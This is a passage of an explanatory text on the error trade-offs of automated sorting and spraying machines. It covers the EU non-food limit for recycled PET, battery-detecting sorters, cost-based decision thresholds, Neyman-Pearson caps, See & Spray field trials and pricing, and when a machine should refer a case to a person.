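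Franz and Welle also estimated the average non-food share from the PET market. Excluding fibres, about 77% of the resin went into drinks bottles and 4% into non-food packaging. If recyclers received all of this packaging and nothing else, the non-food share would be 4/81, or about 5%. They mention a rough American estimate of 20%, based on 1999 figures, but think such a high share is unlikely except in certain local collections.

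Origin is a good proxy only if someone keeps track of it. A dealer can mix deposit bottles with kerbside ones, and the flakes made from them will look the same. Waste from outside Europe may have a different history, and Lambré and colleagues concluded that they could not assume it was as clean as European waste. But they lacked reliable data, so they kept the same assumed contamination level for both.

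The 2022 regulation therefore relies on records. It requires separate collection, traceability of each batch back to the first sorting, and an independently certified quality system. A draft amendment of July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2022/1616* (2026), would require a declaration with each batch of plastic sent to the recycler. Its draft annex, *Annexes to the Commission Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) 2022/1616* (2026), would have the supplier state what percentage came from deposit schemes and add a laboratory test for contaminants, with limits in parts per million. However, the recycler would still depend on the paperwork to know the non-food share of a load of flakes.

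### Where the 5% limit comes from

The 2022 regulation allows post-consumer PET into this kind of recycling only if at most 5% of it, by weight, was used in contact with something other than food. The limit applies to the washed input, before the recycler heats it under vacuum or flowing gas to drive out absorbed chemicals. EFSA assesses each recycling process separately, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise it.

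The safety assessment starts with consumers who misuse food bottles. A European survey of flakes from some 7,000 to 10,000 bottles found three cases of severe contamination with the solvents toluene and xylene, or 0.03–0.04% of the bottles. The worst bottle had an estimated 4,500–6,750 mg of toluene per kilogram. Recycling dilutes this, because it mixes the plastic with that of thousands of clean bottles:

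0.0004 × 6,750 mg/kg = 2.7 mg/kg.

EFSA's experts rounded this up to 3 mg/kg and use it as the assumed level of any single contaminant at the start of recycling.

They then work backwards from what a person could safely swallow. Since nobody knows which chemicals will turn up, they assume that an unknown contaminant may damage DNA, and they allow 0.0025 micrograms (µg) a day per kilogram of body weight. The most exposed person is a baby whose formula is made up with bottled water, at 0.26 kg of water a day per kilogram of body weight. The water may therefore contain

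0.0025 / 0.26 ≈ 0.0096 µg/kg.

The standard model of how chemicals move from plastic into food overestimates the movement about fivefold for small molecules. The experts therefore accept a modelled figure five times as high as they otherwise would, 0.048 µg/kg, and twice that figure for larger molecules. They use these figures to calculate how much of each test chemical may remain in the recycled plastic.

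Lambré, Crebelli and colleagues (2025), in *Safety assessment of the process Gneuss 5 used to recycle post-consumer PET*, applied this method to a German process. The applicant had deliberately contaminated flakes and measured how much of each chemical the process removed. Benzophenone was the hardest to remove, but the process still removed 96.5% of it. That would reduce a starting level of 3 mg/kg to about 0.106 mg/kg, below the permitted 0.15 mg/kg.

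The limit on non-food packaging adds a margin. In the studies that EFSA's experts reviewed, the highest average for 2-butanone in non-food containers was 20 mg/kg. If those containers make up 5% of the input, the average over the whole input is 1 mg/kg, well below the assumed 3 mg/kg. The same calculation gives 4.5 mg/kg for ethanol, which the experts accepted partly because people take in far more ethanol from other sources. 2-butanone would not reach 3 mg/kg until non-food containers made up 15% of the input, so a load does not become dangerous just because it contains 6%.

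Franz and Welle go further and argue that even 20% non-food input would be safe, though the legal limit remains 5%. Their hardest case is a group of seven substances that they could not identify and assumed to damage DNA. With 5% non-food input, the standard model puts a baby's exposure to these at half the permitted amount. At 20%, it would be twice the permitted amount, so their conclusion depends on a second model, which predicts much less movement out of the plastic. EFSA's later guidance gives them some support, because with its fivefold allowance, the standard model's figure for 20%, about 0.033 µg/kg, is below the accepted 0.048. Their institute also prepares applications for recycling companies, including the one for Gneuss 5, but others can check the calculation.

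All of this reasoning depends on averaging over a large amount of melted plastic, in which even the worst toluene bottle in the survey is acceptable if enough clean bottles dilute it. The 5% limit therefore applies to a stream of material and does not allow a sorter to misclassify 5% of objects.

### One sorter in two plants

Suppose a sorter removes 75% of non-food items (its recall) and wrongly ejects 5% of food items (its false-positive rate) wherever it is installed. Two plants each use one to sort 10,000 items, but the amount of non-food packaging among those items differs between the plants.

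| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-food items in the input | 1,500 (15%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Non-food items left after sorting | 375 | 750 |
| Food items left after sorting | 8,075 | 6,650 |
| Non-food share of the output | 4.4% | 10.1% |

If all items weigh the same, plant A meets the limit and plant B has twice the permitted share. Both input shares are invented, and 30% is higher than any share Franz and Welle report for PET.

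With *b* for the non-food share of the input, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

non-food share of the output = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

With the result set to 5%, this sorter can handle input containing up to one-sixth (16.7%) non-food items. To pass in plant B with the same false-positive rate, it would need a recall of at least 88.3%.

Plant B could also run the output through the sorter again. If the errors on the two passes were independent, the non-food share would fall to 2.9% and the plant would lose nearly 10% of the food packages. But the non-food bottles that get through the first time are disproportionately those that look like drinks bottles, so most of them would probably get through again. Plant B could instead mix its output with slightly more than the same weight of pure deposit bottles. This would bring the non-food share below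 5% without the sorter detecting any more shampoo bottles. EFSA's experts say that recyclers should not include non-food containers on purpose, and dilution makes it easier to be careless about them.

Differences in weight between items can also change the result, because the regulation's limit is by weight and a camera counts objects. If each non-food item in plant A weighed twice as much as a food item, the output would be 8.5% non-food by weight and the plant would fail.

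A manufacturer therefore cannot promise that its sorter meets the limit without also specifying the input. The plant has to keep checking that input, because a change in local collection could give plant A input like plant B's even if the machine stays the same. In the Gneuss 5 assessment, Lambré and colleagues recommended verifying the non-food share periodically.

### Batteries inside discarded products

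A single lithium battery can start a fire if a machine crushes it, however much harmless waste surrounds it. Fraunhofer IIS's *Fewer battery fires in recycling plants thanks to sensor-based waste sorting* reports figures from BDE, the German waste industry's association. More than 10,000 fires a year break out in German sorting plants, about 80% of them caused by lithium-ion batteries and cells. The damage comes to around a billion euros, or very roughly €100,000 per fire.

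Many of these batteries are inside electric toothbrushes, phones or musical greeting cards that people have thrown out with their packaging. An ordinary camera captures only the casing. Software could be trained to recognise toothbrushes, but some toothbrushes have no battery, and a musical greeting card may look like any other card.

X-rays can reveal a battery inside a device because they pass through the casing. A different sensor can solve much of the battery problem because the battery is still there when the machine has to decide, whereas a bottle's former contents are mostly gone. But the fire risk also depends on the battery's charge and on whether it gets damaged, so "contains a lithium battery" is still a proxy for "may catch fire", though a much closer one than "looks like a toothbrush".

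Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, has built a prototype called DangerSort. A belt carries waste between an X-ray source and a detector at up to three metres a second. Software adapted from autonomous driving looks for devices with lithium batteries, and a row of air nozzles, each about 5 mm across, blows them into a separate chamber. At full speed, a ten-millisecond timing error would move the air blast 3 cm along the belt, more than the width of a typical button cell. The developers also have to handle e-bike batteries weighing ten kilograms.

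Fraunhofer IIS describes how the prototype works but doesn't say what share of batteries it finds or how often it ejects something harmless. When Fraunhofer published the description, the machine was still in test operation, and a first practical trial at the waste company LOBBE was to follow. The design is plausible, but we can't estimate from this description how many fires it would prevent.

A sorter's recall and false-positive rate both matter. Suppose a plant handles 100,000 objects a day, 100 of which contain batteries. A sorter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would eject 95 objects with batteries and 999 harmless ones. About 9% of these would contain batteries. That may be acceptable, because workers can check the ejected objects and the plant would divert only about 1% of its harmless waste.

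The stream that continues into the plant would be 99.995% free of batteries by count, yet it would still contain five of them every day. That purity would be excellent for recycling food packaging, but it is almost useless for judging fire safety, which depends on how many batteries get through and how likely each one is to ignite. If the plant lowered the decision threshold so that recall rose to 99% and the false-positive rate to 5%, one battery a day would get through, and the sorter would eject 4,995 harmless objects. To decide whether that is worthwhile, the plant can use a general threshold formula to weigh the cost of a fire against the cost of handling the extra waste.

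### What limits sorting robots

Recognising an object does not help if the machine can't pick it up. For the NIST study *Robotic Sorting and Artificial Intelligence in Material Recovery Facilities*, Haldankar and Schumacher (2026) reviewed published research and interviewed people in the recycling industry. The interviews suggested that companies are moving away from robots because they were too slow and unreliable and their grippers did not work well enough. The study also lists limits in the AI and in the data available to train it. The interviews are better evidence of why companies are moving away from robots than of how often any particular robot fails.

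*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) attributes part of the gripping problem to the vacuum suction that commercial sorting robots use, which is fast but works poorly on flexible objects and on surfaces that are not flat. Household waste is full of both. If software recognises 95% of the target objects and the gripper removes 80% of those, the machine's recall is only 76%. Better recognition alone could raise recall to at most 80%. According to the same paper, robots typically work on the residual line, where plants make a last attempt to recover recyclable material that earlier sorting missed, before it goes to landfill.

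Automated sorting as a whole is still growing. Resource Recycling reports that the American waste company WM has installed AI sorting technology in nearly three dozen facilities and almost doubled their output, to 40–45 tons an hour. Haldankar and Schumacher's interviewees were also finding more use for AI that only detects objects, particularly for checking quality and monitoring plants.

Software of this kind suits a limit on a stream, because it can estimate the non-food share without having to classify every bottle correctly. Suppose a camera has the same error rates as the sorter in plants A and B, and flags 8.5% of the items on a belt as non-food. That percentage includes some food packages and leaves out some non-food ones. With *p* for the share it flags, the true share is

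*b* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.085 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 5%.

If all items weigh the same, the belt is exactly at the limit, though the raw count puts it well over. The raw count can also be too low: when the true share is 30%, the camera flags only 26%. The correction works only while the camera's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, so staff would have to remeasure both from time to time by sorting samples by hand.

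## How are the costs of a wrong action and a missed target weighed?

Whoever sets a battery sorter's decision threshold has to decide how many harmless objects are worth ejecting to stop one more battery. The usual method is to assign a penalty to each type of error and choose the threshold with the lowest expected total penalty.

### The threshold rule

Suppose the software gives a thing a probability *p* of being a target. If the machine acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a wrong action costs *A*. If it does nothing, it misses a target with probability *p*, and a missed target costs *M*. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pM*, which rearranges to

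*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If both errors are equally bad, the machine should act when the probability that it has detected a target is above 0.5. If missing a target is nine times as bad as a wrong action, the threshold falls to 0.1, so the machine should act on many things that are probably not targets. *Advanced Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, likewise notes that the less probable class can be the better choice.

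*A* and *M* are the extra costs of a wrong decision compared with the right decision in the same case. Missing a weed saves the herbicide needed to kill it. If a spray costs *h* and a surviving weed does damage *D*, then *A* = *h*, *M* = *D* − *h*, and the threshold is *h*/*D*. Setting *M* to the full damage would leave out the saved herbicide. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* sets out when a table of such costs is coherent, because people easily write down incoherent ones.

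The rule can also decide between two settings when nobody trusts the scores. In the earlier battery example, the lower threshold stopped four more batteries a day and ejected 3,996 more harmless objects, so batteries made up 0.1% of the additional ejections. Suppose that handling a harmless object costs 10 cents, and that one in 1,000 batteries that get through starts a fire costing €100,000. A missed battery then costs €100 on average, and the threshold is

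0.10 / (0.10 + 100) ≈ 0.1%.

The plant would just break even. If one battery in 200 started a fire, the lower threshold would save about €1,600 a day.

### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated scores, so that, for example, 80% of the things scored 0.8 are targets. Calibration depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a sprayer in a field where half the plants are weeds, and a farmer then uses it in a field where one plant in ten is a weed. In the first field, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the plant is a weed. In the second, the odds before looking at the plant are 1 to 9 instead of even, so the same image gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. The machine would still score the plant 0.8 and, with a threshold of 0.5, spray it, although it is probably crop.

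The rule also needs costs that people can price and add up. Herbicide and lost soybeans have market prices, but most people would reject any price for a child's life, and many would reject one for a koala's. Even where money is the right measure, minimising the expected cost can be the wrong goal. A one in 1,000 chance of losing a million euros has the same expected cost as a certain loss of €1,000, but only the million-euro loss might close a small recycling plant.

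Finally, the rule treats each decision separately. This assumption fails for a sprayer whenever one burst covers several plants. It also fails for a trap when the animals it kills by mistake are rare, because each death matters more as fewer animals remain.

### Capping one kind of error

Engineers can instead set a maximum for one error rate and then make the other as low as possible. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. For example, to keep a sprayer from hitting more than 1% of protected plants, engineers could score 2,000 images of those plants and choose the threshold that only 20 exceed.

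The two approaches are closely related. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a given sensor reading comes from a target than from a non-target. With *b* for the base rate, the cost rule becomes

*L* > (*A*/*M*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule under a cap also acts when *L* exceeds a cut-off. But the engineers choose this cut-off by how many non-targets exceed it, so they don't need costs or a base rate. The cap still holds in a field with fewer weeds, as long as the non-targets look the same.

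A cap is therefore the better choice when people cannot agree on how much weight to give the error, when nobody knows the base rate, or when the person choosing the threshold does not bear the consequences of the error. Engineers can also combine caps with weights. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes a version with several classes that caps the errors for high-risk classes and weights the remaining errors. A sprayer could have a strict cap on how often it sprays a rare orchid and an ordinary weight for herbicide wasted on soybeans.

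Limiting one error can make the other very large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates this with COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The paper adds the option of leaving some cases undecided, and a machine could refer those cases to a person.

A cap also implies a judgment about how bad a wrong action is relative to a missed target. If the engineers can meet the 1% cap only with a calibrated threshold of 0.99, they are in effect treating a wrong action as 99 times as bad as a missed target. In an easier field, a threshold of 0.3 might meet the same cap, which would treat a wrong action as less than half as bad as a missed target. The sprayer would then hit protected plants that it could have spared by missing only a few more targets. Where people can set a minimum for how bad a wrong action is relative to a missed target, engineers can calculate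 one threshold from that minimum and another from the cap, then use the higher one.

A cap on a rate also does not limit the number of errors, which grows with the number of protected plants the sprayer passes. Classifiers also tend to exceed their caps in use. In simulations for *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026), classifiers tuned to find 95% of positive cases found fewer than 95% on average in new data. The suspected reason is that the same data were used to build and check the classifier. Engineers therefore need to aim for a stricter figure than the one they promise, and to check it on fresh data. A cap established in one region may also fail in another where the plants look different. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) offers a method that uses data from the old setting when they help and otherwise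 performs as well as if it had ignored them.

### Trials in five states

Farmers who buy a commercial sprayer choose from a few named settings and cannot enter *A* and *M* themselves. Until recently, they had no published evidence of what these settings did. In 2022, Avent and colleagues tested three of the five settings on John Deere's system in 11 experiments with maize, cotton and soybeans in Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina. They sprayed 14, 21 or 28 days after planting, at the highest, medium or lowest sensitivity (thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9), and compared these plots with others that they sprayed entirely. The dyed herbicide described earlier showed which of the 7,971 staked weeds the spray had reached.

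The analysis covered 7,164 weeds. It excluded species with too few misses to analyse and weeds more than 25 cm tall and wide, which the machine never missed. A fitted equation predicted the odds of treatment from the threshold and the weed's size, type and position. The threshold had by far the strongest effect. Each extra centimetre of width raised the odds by 15%, and each extra centimetre of height raised them by 7%. The crop and the density of weeds made no clear difference.

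The equation gives the following rates for weeds of median size between soybean rows. The outer two columns are the published figures, and the middle two are calculated from the published effect of the threshold.

| Weed group | Threshold 0 (sprays everything) | Highest setting (0.4) | Medium setting (0.7) | Lowest setting (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning glories | 99.6% | 98% | 93% | 84.4% |
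| Grasses | 99.1% | 96% | 85% | 70.3% |
| Low-growing broadleaf weeds | 99.1% | 95% | 84% | 68.8% |
| Mallow family | 98.9% | 94% | 80% | 62.9% |
| Yellow nutsedge | 98.5% | 92% | 75% | 55.8% |
| Pigweed family | 98.0% | 89% | 69% | 48.3% |

The paper presents the fall in the treatment rate from 98.0% to 48.3% for the pigweed family, which includes Palmer amaranth, as a range across the sensitivity settings. But the 98.0% figure corresponds to a threshold of zero. According to the paper, raising the threshold from zero to 0.9 multiplies the odds of treatment by 0.0192. A rate of 98.0% means odds of 49 to 1, and 49 × 0.0192 is about 0.94, or a rate of 48%. Even the highest targeted setting would therefore miss roughly one median-sized pigweed in ten.

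Size explains part of the difference between groups, since the median pigweed was 1.9 cm tall and the median nutsedge 7.6 cm. After adjustment for size and the other factors, nutsedge was the hardest to treat, probably because little of its thin, upright leaves is visible to a camera pointed down.

These rates are estimates from one equation for all the sites, which assumes the threshold affects every species in the same way. For a pigweed 2.5 cm tall and wide at the medium setting, the 95% confidence interval runs from 69% to 84%. John Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology paid for the work, and three of the researchers are Blue River employees. The company has updated the software since 2022, so current machines may do better. The largest gap is that nobody measured how much spray landed where there were no weeds, so the trials show how many weeds each setting missed but not how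 many wasted sprays it avoided.

### What the settings imply about costs

Solving the threshold rule for the ratio of the costs gives *A*/*M* = *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the threshold. If the sprayer's scores were calibrated, each threshold setting would correspond to a particular judgment of how bad a wrong action is compared with a missed target.

| Setting in 2022 | Threshold | Cost of a wasted spray relative to a missed weed | Pigweeds 2.5 cm tall and wide that the machine treated |
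|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 0.67 times | 91.1% |
| Medium | 0.7 | 2.3 times | 73.3% |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 9 times | 53.2% |

Herbicide prices make these ratios easier to judge. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025), a University of Arkansas announcement, uses an average of $20 an acre for herbicide sprayed after the crop has emerged. That is half a cent per square metre, so spraying two square metres needlessly costs about a cent. A threshold of 0.9 would then be right only if a surviving weed did about 1.1 cents of damage in total. That is hard to believe of a plant that, according to GROW (2024), an American weed-management network, can produce about 600,000 seeds.

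Spraying may also cost more than the price of the herbicide, because some herbicides slightly injure even tolerant crops. John Deere (2025) reports that, in trials it commissioned in seven states, targeted spraying raised soybean yields by an average of two bushels an acre. At $10 a bushel, that gain is worth as much as the herbicide for the whole acre. If the gain is real, *A* could be several times the price of the herbicide, but a few cents' worth of damage from the surviving weed would still justify the lowest setting.

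The ratios hold only if the scores are calibrated, and there is no published evidence that they are. If 95% rather than 70% of the pixels scored 0.7 were weed, the medium setting would be far more cautious about wasting spray than the table suggests. The software also scores individual pixels, while the costs depend on whole plants and patches of ground. The ratios are therefore most useful as a reason to ask the manufacturer what each setting assumes.

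Avent and colleagues suggest the lowest setting for farmers who want to kill only large weeds, such as volunteer crops, and for sprayers with two tanks that cover the whole field with one herbicide and add a second where the camera detects a weed. With two tanks, a missed weed still gets some herbicide, so *M* is smaller and a higher threshold makes sense.

They also propose a different control that would let the operator enter the size of weed to kill. The machine would then choose a threshold that gives at least a 90% chance of treating a weed of that size, which would cap missed targets. Interpolating between their published rates gives a threshold of about 0.43 for a pigweed 2.5 cm tall and wide. A 95% chance would need a threshold of about 0.26, lower than any targeted setting they tested.

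### Three seasons in Arkansas

A weed that survives can cost the farmer money for years, which a one-season trial cannot measure. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2024) found that targeted spraying on a medium setting used 28.4% to 62.4% less herbicide than spraying the whole field and controlled weeds about as well.

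The same group then followed 18 plots in a soybean field at Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024, giving each plot the same treatment every year (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025, *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*). They sprayed a herbicide across every plot at planting. For the two later applications, they sprayed six plots completely and used targeted spraying on the other twelve, six at the highest sensitivity and six at the lowest.

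Lovett announced that the machine saved 43% to 59% of the herbicide. According to the published paper, the area sprayed differed between settings only in the first of the two later applications, when the machine sprayed 57.9% of the area at the highest sensitivity and 41.3% at the lowest. In the second, it sprayed about half the area at either setting.

| Three-year results | Sprayed everything | Highest sensitivity | Lowest sensitivity |
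|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two later applications, per hectare | $227 | $141 | $119 |
| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |
| Palmer amaranth left at harvest, plants per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Growth in weed density per year | 67% | 67% | 262% |

At the lowest sensitivity, weed density rose more than tenfold in two years, from 867 plants per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. Lovett gives annual growth of 280% for Palmer amaranth, the most common weed in the field, while the later paper gives 262% for all weeds.

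Timing explains much of this. The second application came 11 to 21 days after the first, and by then many of the small weeds that the machine had missed were too big for the herbicide to kill, so they went on to set seed. After the third harvest, the researchers took soil samples from each plot and germinated the seeds in a greenhouse. Since the first year, the number of Palmer amaranth seedlings had risen by 2,246 per square metre at the lowest sensitivity, 1,077 at the highest and 783 where the researchers had sprayed everything.

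A farmer looking only at the first season's accounts would have had good reason to choose the lowest setting, when weed densities were still similar in all the plots. Over the whole trial, the lowest setting cost $22 a hectare less than the highest and its average yield was 130 kg higher, although the paper reports a clear difference in yield only between the lowest setting and spraying everything. The cost of the missed weeds came later. At Lovett's $20 an acre, one extra application over the whole field would cost $49 a hectare, more than the lowest setting had saved in two seasons.

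The threshold rule can include these later costs if *D* covers every season the weed affects. A threshold of 0.9 was right for the weed that does 1.1 cents' worth of damage. If ten of its seeds grow into similar weeds next year, the total damage is about 12 cents and the right threshold drops to about 0.08. The farmer might reasonably discount future losses, but no ordinary discount rate would bring the threshold back to 0.9.

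A farmer who chooses a low setting to save more this season can expect more weeds the next. More weeds mean a higher base rate and more ground to spray, which erodes the savings. Avent and colleagues expect this to happen, but their three-year study was too short to show it.

The trial used one field and a strong herbicide at planting, so the growth rates may differ elsewhere. Seed may also have spread between plots, since Palmer amaranth can move more than five metres in a year and the harvester blew chaff around. Some of the 67% growth in the other plots may have come from seed from the plots at the lowest setting. If so, the real difference between the settings is larger than the measured one.

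### When the setting matters less

Trials of other sprayers show that low sensitivity can be a reasonable choice. *Optimizing the Use of Green-on-Brown Precision Sprayers* (Barroso, 2025) compared high and low sensitivity on a WEED-IT, the chlorophyll sensor described earlier, in two harvested wheat fields in Oregon.

In one field, most of the weeds were large and stood in tall, thick stubble. The low-sensitivity and high-sensitivity settings both controlled them as well as spraying everything, but the low setting saved 98% of the herbicide and the high setting only 45%, so the high setting used about 27 times as much. The stubble probably caused the difference, since Barroso found that standing stubble set off the sensor more often at high sensitivity even where there were no weeds.

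In the other field, the combine had gone through six days earlier and cut many of the weeds down to bare stalks. With little green left to detect, the low setting controlled only 25% of the weeds. The high setting controlled 50–75%, about as well as spraying everything.

The extra sprays at high sensitivity landed mostly on stubble in the first field and mostly on real weeds in the second. The battery example made the same comparison with numbers. A grower can make this comparison by running a short strip at each setting and checking what the extra sprays hit.

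Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control*, tested a sprayer from a Bosch and BASF joint venture in maize and soybeans in Kansas and Illinois. In a growing crop, the sprayer recognises the rows and sprays anything green between them. Its three settings are called Efficacy, Balanced and Savings, and the manufacturer keeps the thresholds secret.

The settings differed less than their names suggest. In Kansas soybeans in 2023, weeds covered 3.4% of the ground at Efficacy, 5.5% at Balanced and 4.4% at Savings six weeks after spraying, compared with 1.8% where the researchers had sprayed everything. In maize that year, the setting made no clear difference to weed cover. The herbicide used at Efficacy never cost significantly more than at the other two settings. In Illinois maize it cost $129 a hectare, compared with $128 at Savings. If a lower threshold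 wastes so little, the threshold rule favours it even when the benefit is uncertain. Barnhart and colleagues recommend Efficacy.

These results are rougher than those from Arkansas. The researchers estimated weed cover by eye, calculated costs from the sprayer's own records, and had cost figures only for 2023. They also did not follow any plot long enough to show a build-up of seed like the one at Keiser.

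The choice of herbicides often mattered more than the threshold. Plots that were only spot-sprayed usually had the most weeds. In another treatment, the researchers sprayed a basic dose over the whole plot and added more where the machine detected weeds. In Kansas soybeans in 2022, this treatment left the fewest weeds at both the Efficacy and the Savings settings. Weeds that the machine missed had still received the basic dose, so a miss did less harm and the threshold mattered less.

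The designers of this sprayer also built in a trade-off that the operator cannot see in the settings. When leaves hide the gaps between rows, the machine sprays everything. This makes sense if missing a weed is worse than wasting herbicide, but it would be the wrong default if the chemical killed the crop.

### Who sets the threshold, and who bears the errors

On a commercial sprayer, the manufacturer's engineers set the threshold for each setting, such as "medium", and the operator chooses which setting to use. Avent and colleagues knew the thresholds in the 2022 trials, but ordinary operators do not. John Deere can also change them from year to year, depending on performance or savings in its own tests, so a farmer who has found that medium works well could get a different threshold at the same setting after an update.

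University advisers provide some of the missing guidance. *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, tells Arkansas farmers to use at least the high setting against pigweed and to reserve the lowest for volunteer crops. In effect, this sets a separate threshold for each kind of target, based on how much harm a miss does.

The person who chooses the setting may not be there when the missed weeds' seeds come up. A tenant in the last year of a lease keeps this season's savings and leaves the seeds to the next grower. GROW reports that about 2% of Palmer amaranth seeds are still viable after six years, or about 12,000 seeds from a plant that shed 600,000. A contractor who sprays a field once has a similar reason to neglect later seasons, unless the farmer checks the work or might hire the contractor again.

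Neighbours are also affected, because weed seed spreads between fields and can carry herbicide resistance. Researchers have already found Palmer amaranth in Arkansas that resists seven kinds of herbicide. If resistance makes a cheap herbicide useless, every farmer in the area has to buy a more expensive one, whatever setting they used. Lovett reports that careless use of the technology could cost Arkansas producers more than $60 million a year. At $20 an acre, that would mean an extra application on three million acres, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

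Wasted sprays also harm outsiders, since herbicide can reach wild plants and water beyond the field. The farmer's accounts therefore omit part of both *A* and *M*, and it is not obvious from theory alone which way the threshold should move. In the Arkansas trial, though, the case for a higher sensitivity was strong. The US Environmental Protection Agency awards points for measures that protect endangered species from herbicides, and the researchers estimated that both sensitivity settings would earn the same two points.

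A landlord could protect the next tenant by writing a minimum sensitivity into the lease. A limit on the number of Palmer amaranth plants left at harvest would be more reliable, because the manufacturer can change what each sensitivity setting does.

### John Deere's fee for unsprayed acres

How a farmer pays for the sprayer also affects the choice of threshold. Under the licence for the 2024 season, John Deere (2023) charged for every acre the machine passed over with the system switched on, regardless of how much it sprayed. The rate depended on the crop. In 2025 the company introduced an Application Savings Guarantee, under which customers pay $5 for each acre of crop that the machine does not spray. The company said in its 2025 announcement that customers would not pay if See & Spray did not save them money.

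According to John Deere's *Getting Started with See & Spray™ Premium*, "savings" means only a lower volume of spray. The company therefore charges the same for ground where the machine missed a weed as for ground that had no weeds. Farmers whose herbicide costs less than $5 an acre would also pay more in fees than they saved on herbicide.

The fee gives the farmer a small reason to spray more. Leaving an acre unsprayed saves $20 of herbicide at Lovett's average price but adds $5 to the bill, so the net saving is $15. If *f* is the fee on a patch, the threshold falls from *h*/*D* to (*h* − *f*)/*D*. In this case it falls by a quarter, for example from 0.4 to 0.3.

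John Deere, by contrast, would earn 19% more per acre of field at the lowest sensitivity, which let the weeds multiply, than at the highest. Over the two later applications in the Arkansas trial, the machine left the equivalent of 1.11 acres unsprayed for every acre of field at the lowest sensitivity and 0.93 at the highest, so the fees would be $5.53 and $4.64.

There is no evidence that John Deere has raised its thresholds to collect more fees. Customers whose fields fill with weeds may buy another make of sprayer, which could cost the company far more than 89 cents an acre. The company also helped to pay for the trial that exposed the problem with its lowest setting. But farmers have no easy way to check as long as the company can change the thresholds without telling operators what they are. In their paper on the 2022 trials, Avent and colleagues called for more openness about the thresholds,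 arguing that operators need it to make an informed choice.

Customers can also avoid the conflict by paying a fixed price. John Deere offers an unlimited licence for $28,000 a year, which equals the fee on 5,600 unsprayed acres. AgTechNavigator's *John Deere reveals See & Spray Gen 2* (2026) reports that buyers of the 2027 models will still be able to choose between the licence and the per-acre fee. The company used to charge $1 an acre on fallow land, but Ladd told AgTechNavigator for *Beyond spraying* (2026) that it would drop this charge after 1 April 2026. With the licence, or on fallow land after that date, the company's income from a pass over the field no longer depends on how many weeds the machine leaves standing.

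## When should the machine hold back or ask a person?

At any sensitivity setting, a sprayer sprays the plants that score above a threshold and leaves the rest alone. If a clearly visible soybean and a green smudge that could be anything both score below the threshold, the sprayer treats them the same way. Engineers can add a third option, abstention, in which the machine holds back on the smudge or refers it to a person. Asking takes a person's time, so the machine needs a rule for when to ask.

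### "Not a target" and "unknown"

Classing a seedling as a soybean gives evidence that it is not a weed, but failing to classify it does not. The right treatment of an unidentified object depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The grower in the earlier soybean example sprays unidentified seedlings because the crop tolerates the herbicide. A poison trap should leave an unidentified animal alone. A battery sorter can eject a doubtful object for a worker to check.

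A rule that refers things with middling scores to a person may not catch everything the software fails to classify. A half-hidden seedling may look partly like a weed and partly like a soybean, so its score will usually fall in the middle and the rule will refer it to a person. Something unlike any of the training images can get any score, including one close to 1, so the rule may let the machine act on it.

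### Chow's rule

As before, *p* is the probability that a thing is a target, *A* the cost of a wrong action and *M* the cost of a missed target, so acting costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average and leaving the thing alone costs *pM*. Let *c* be the cost of asking a person, and suppose for now that the person answers at once and is always right. Asking is cheaper than leaving the thing alone when *p* > *c*/*M*, and cheaper than acting when *p* < 1 − *c*/*A*. The machine should therefore ask when

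*c*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *c*/*A*.

Engineers call referring uncertain cases to a person Chow's reject option, after C.-K. Chow, who wrote about character recognition in 1957 and 1970. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) still cites those papers. In the simplest version, either kind of error carries a penalty of 1, and referring a case carries a penalty of *c*, which is less than ½. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, such as target and non-target. The machine refers a case when the probability that it is a target lies between *c* and 1 − *c*.

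Suppose the harm of a wrong action is scored as 100, a missed target as 10 and a question as 2. The machine should then hold back if the probability that the target is legitimate is below 2/10 = 0.2, act if it is above 1 − 2/100 = 0.98, and ask a person if it is in between.

| Probability of a target | Average cost of acting | Average cost of leaving alone | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
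| 0.10 | 90 | 1 | 2 | Leave alone |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 5 | 9.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 1 | 9.9 | 2 | Act |

If the machine could not ask a person, it would act only when the probability that the target is legitimate exceeded 100/110, or about 0.91. Asking reduces the expected loss most at that probability, because acting and leaving the target alone each have an expected loss of about 9.1 there. If asking itself carried a loss greater than 9.1, the machine should never ask.

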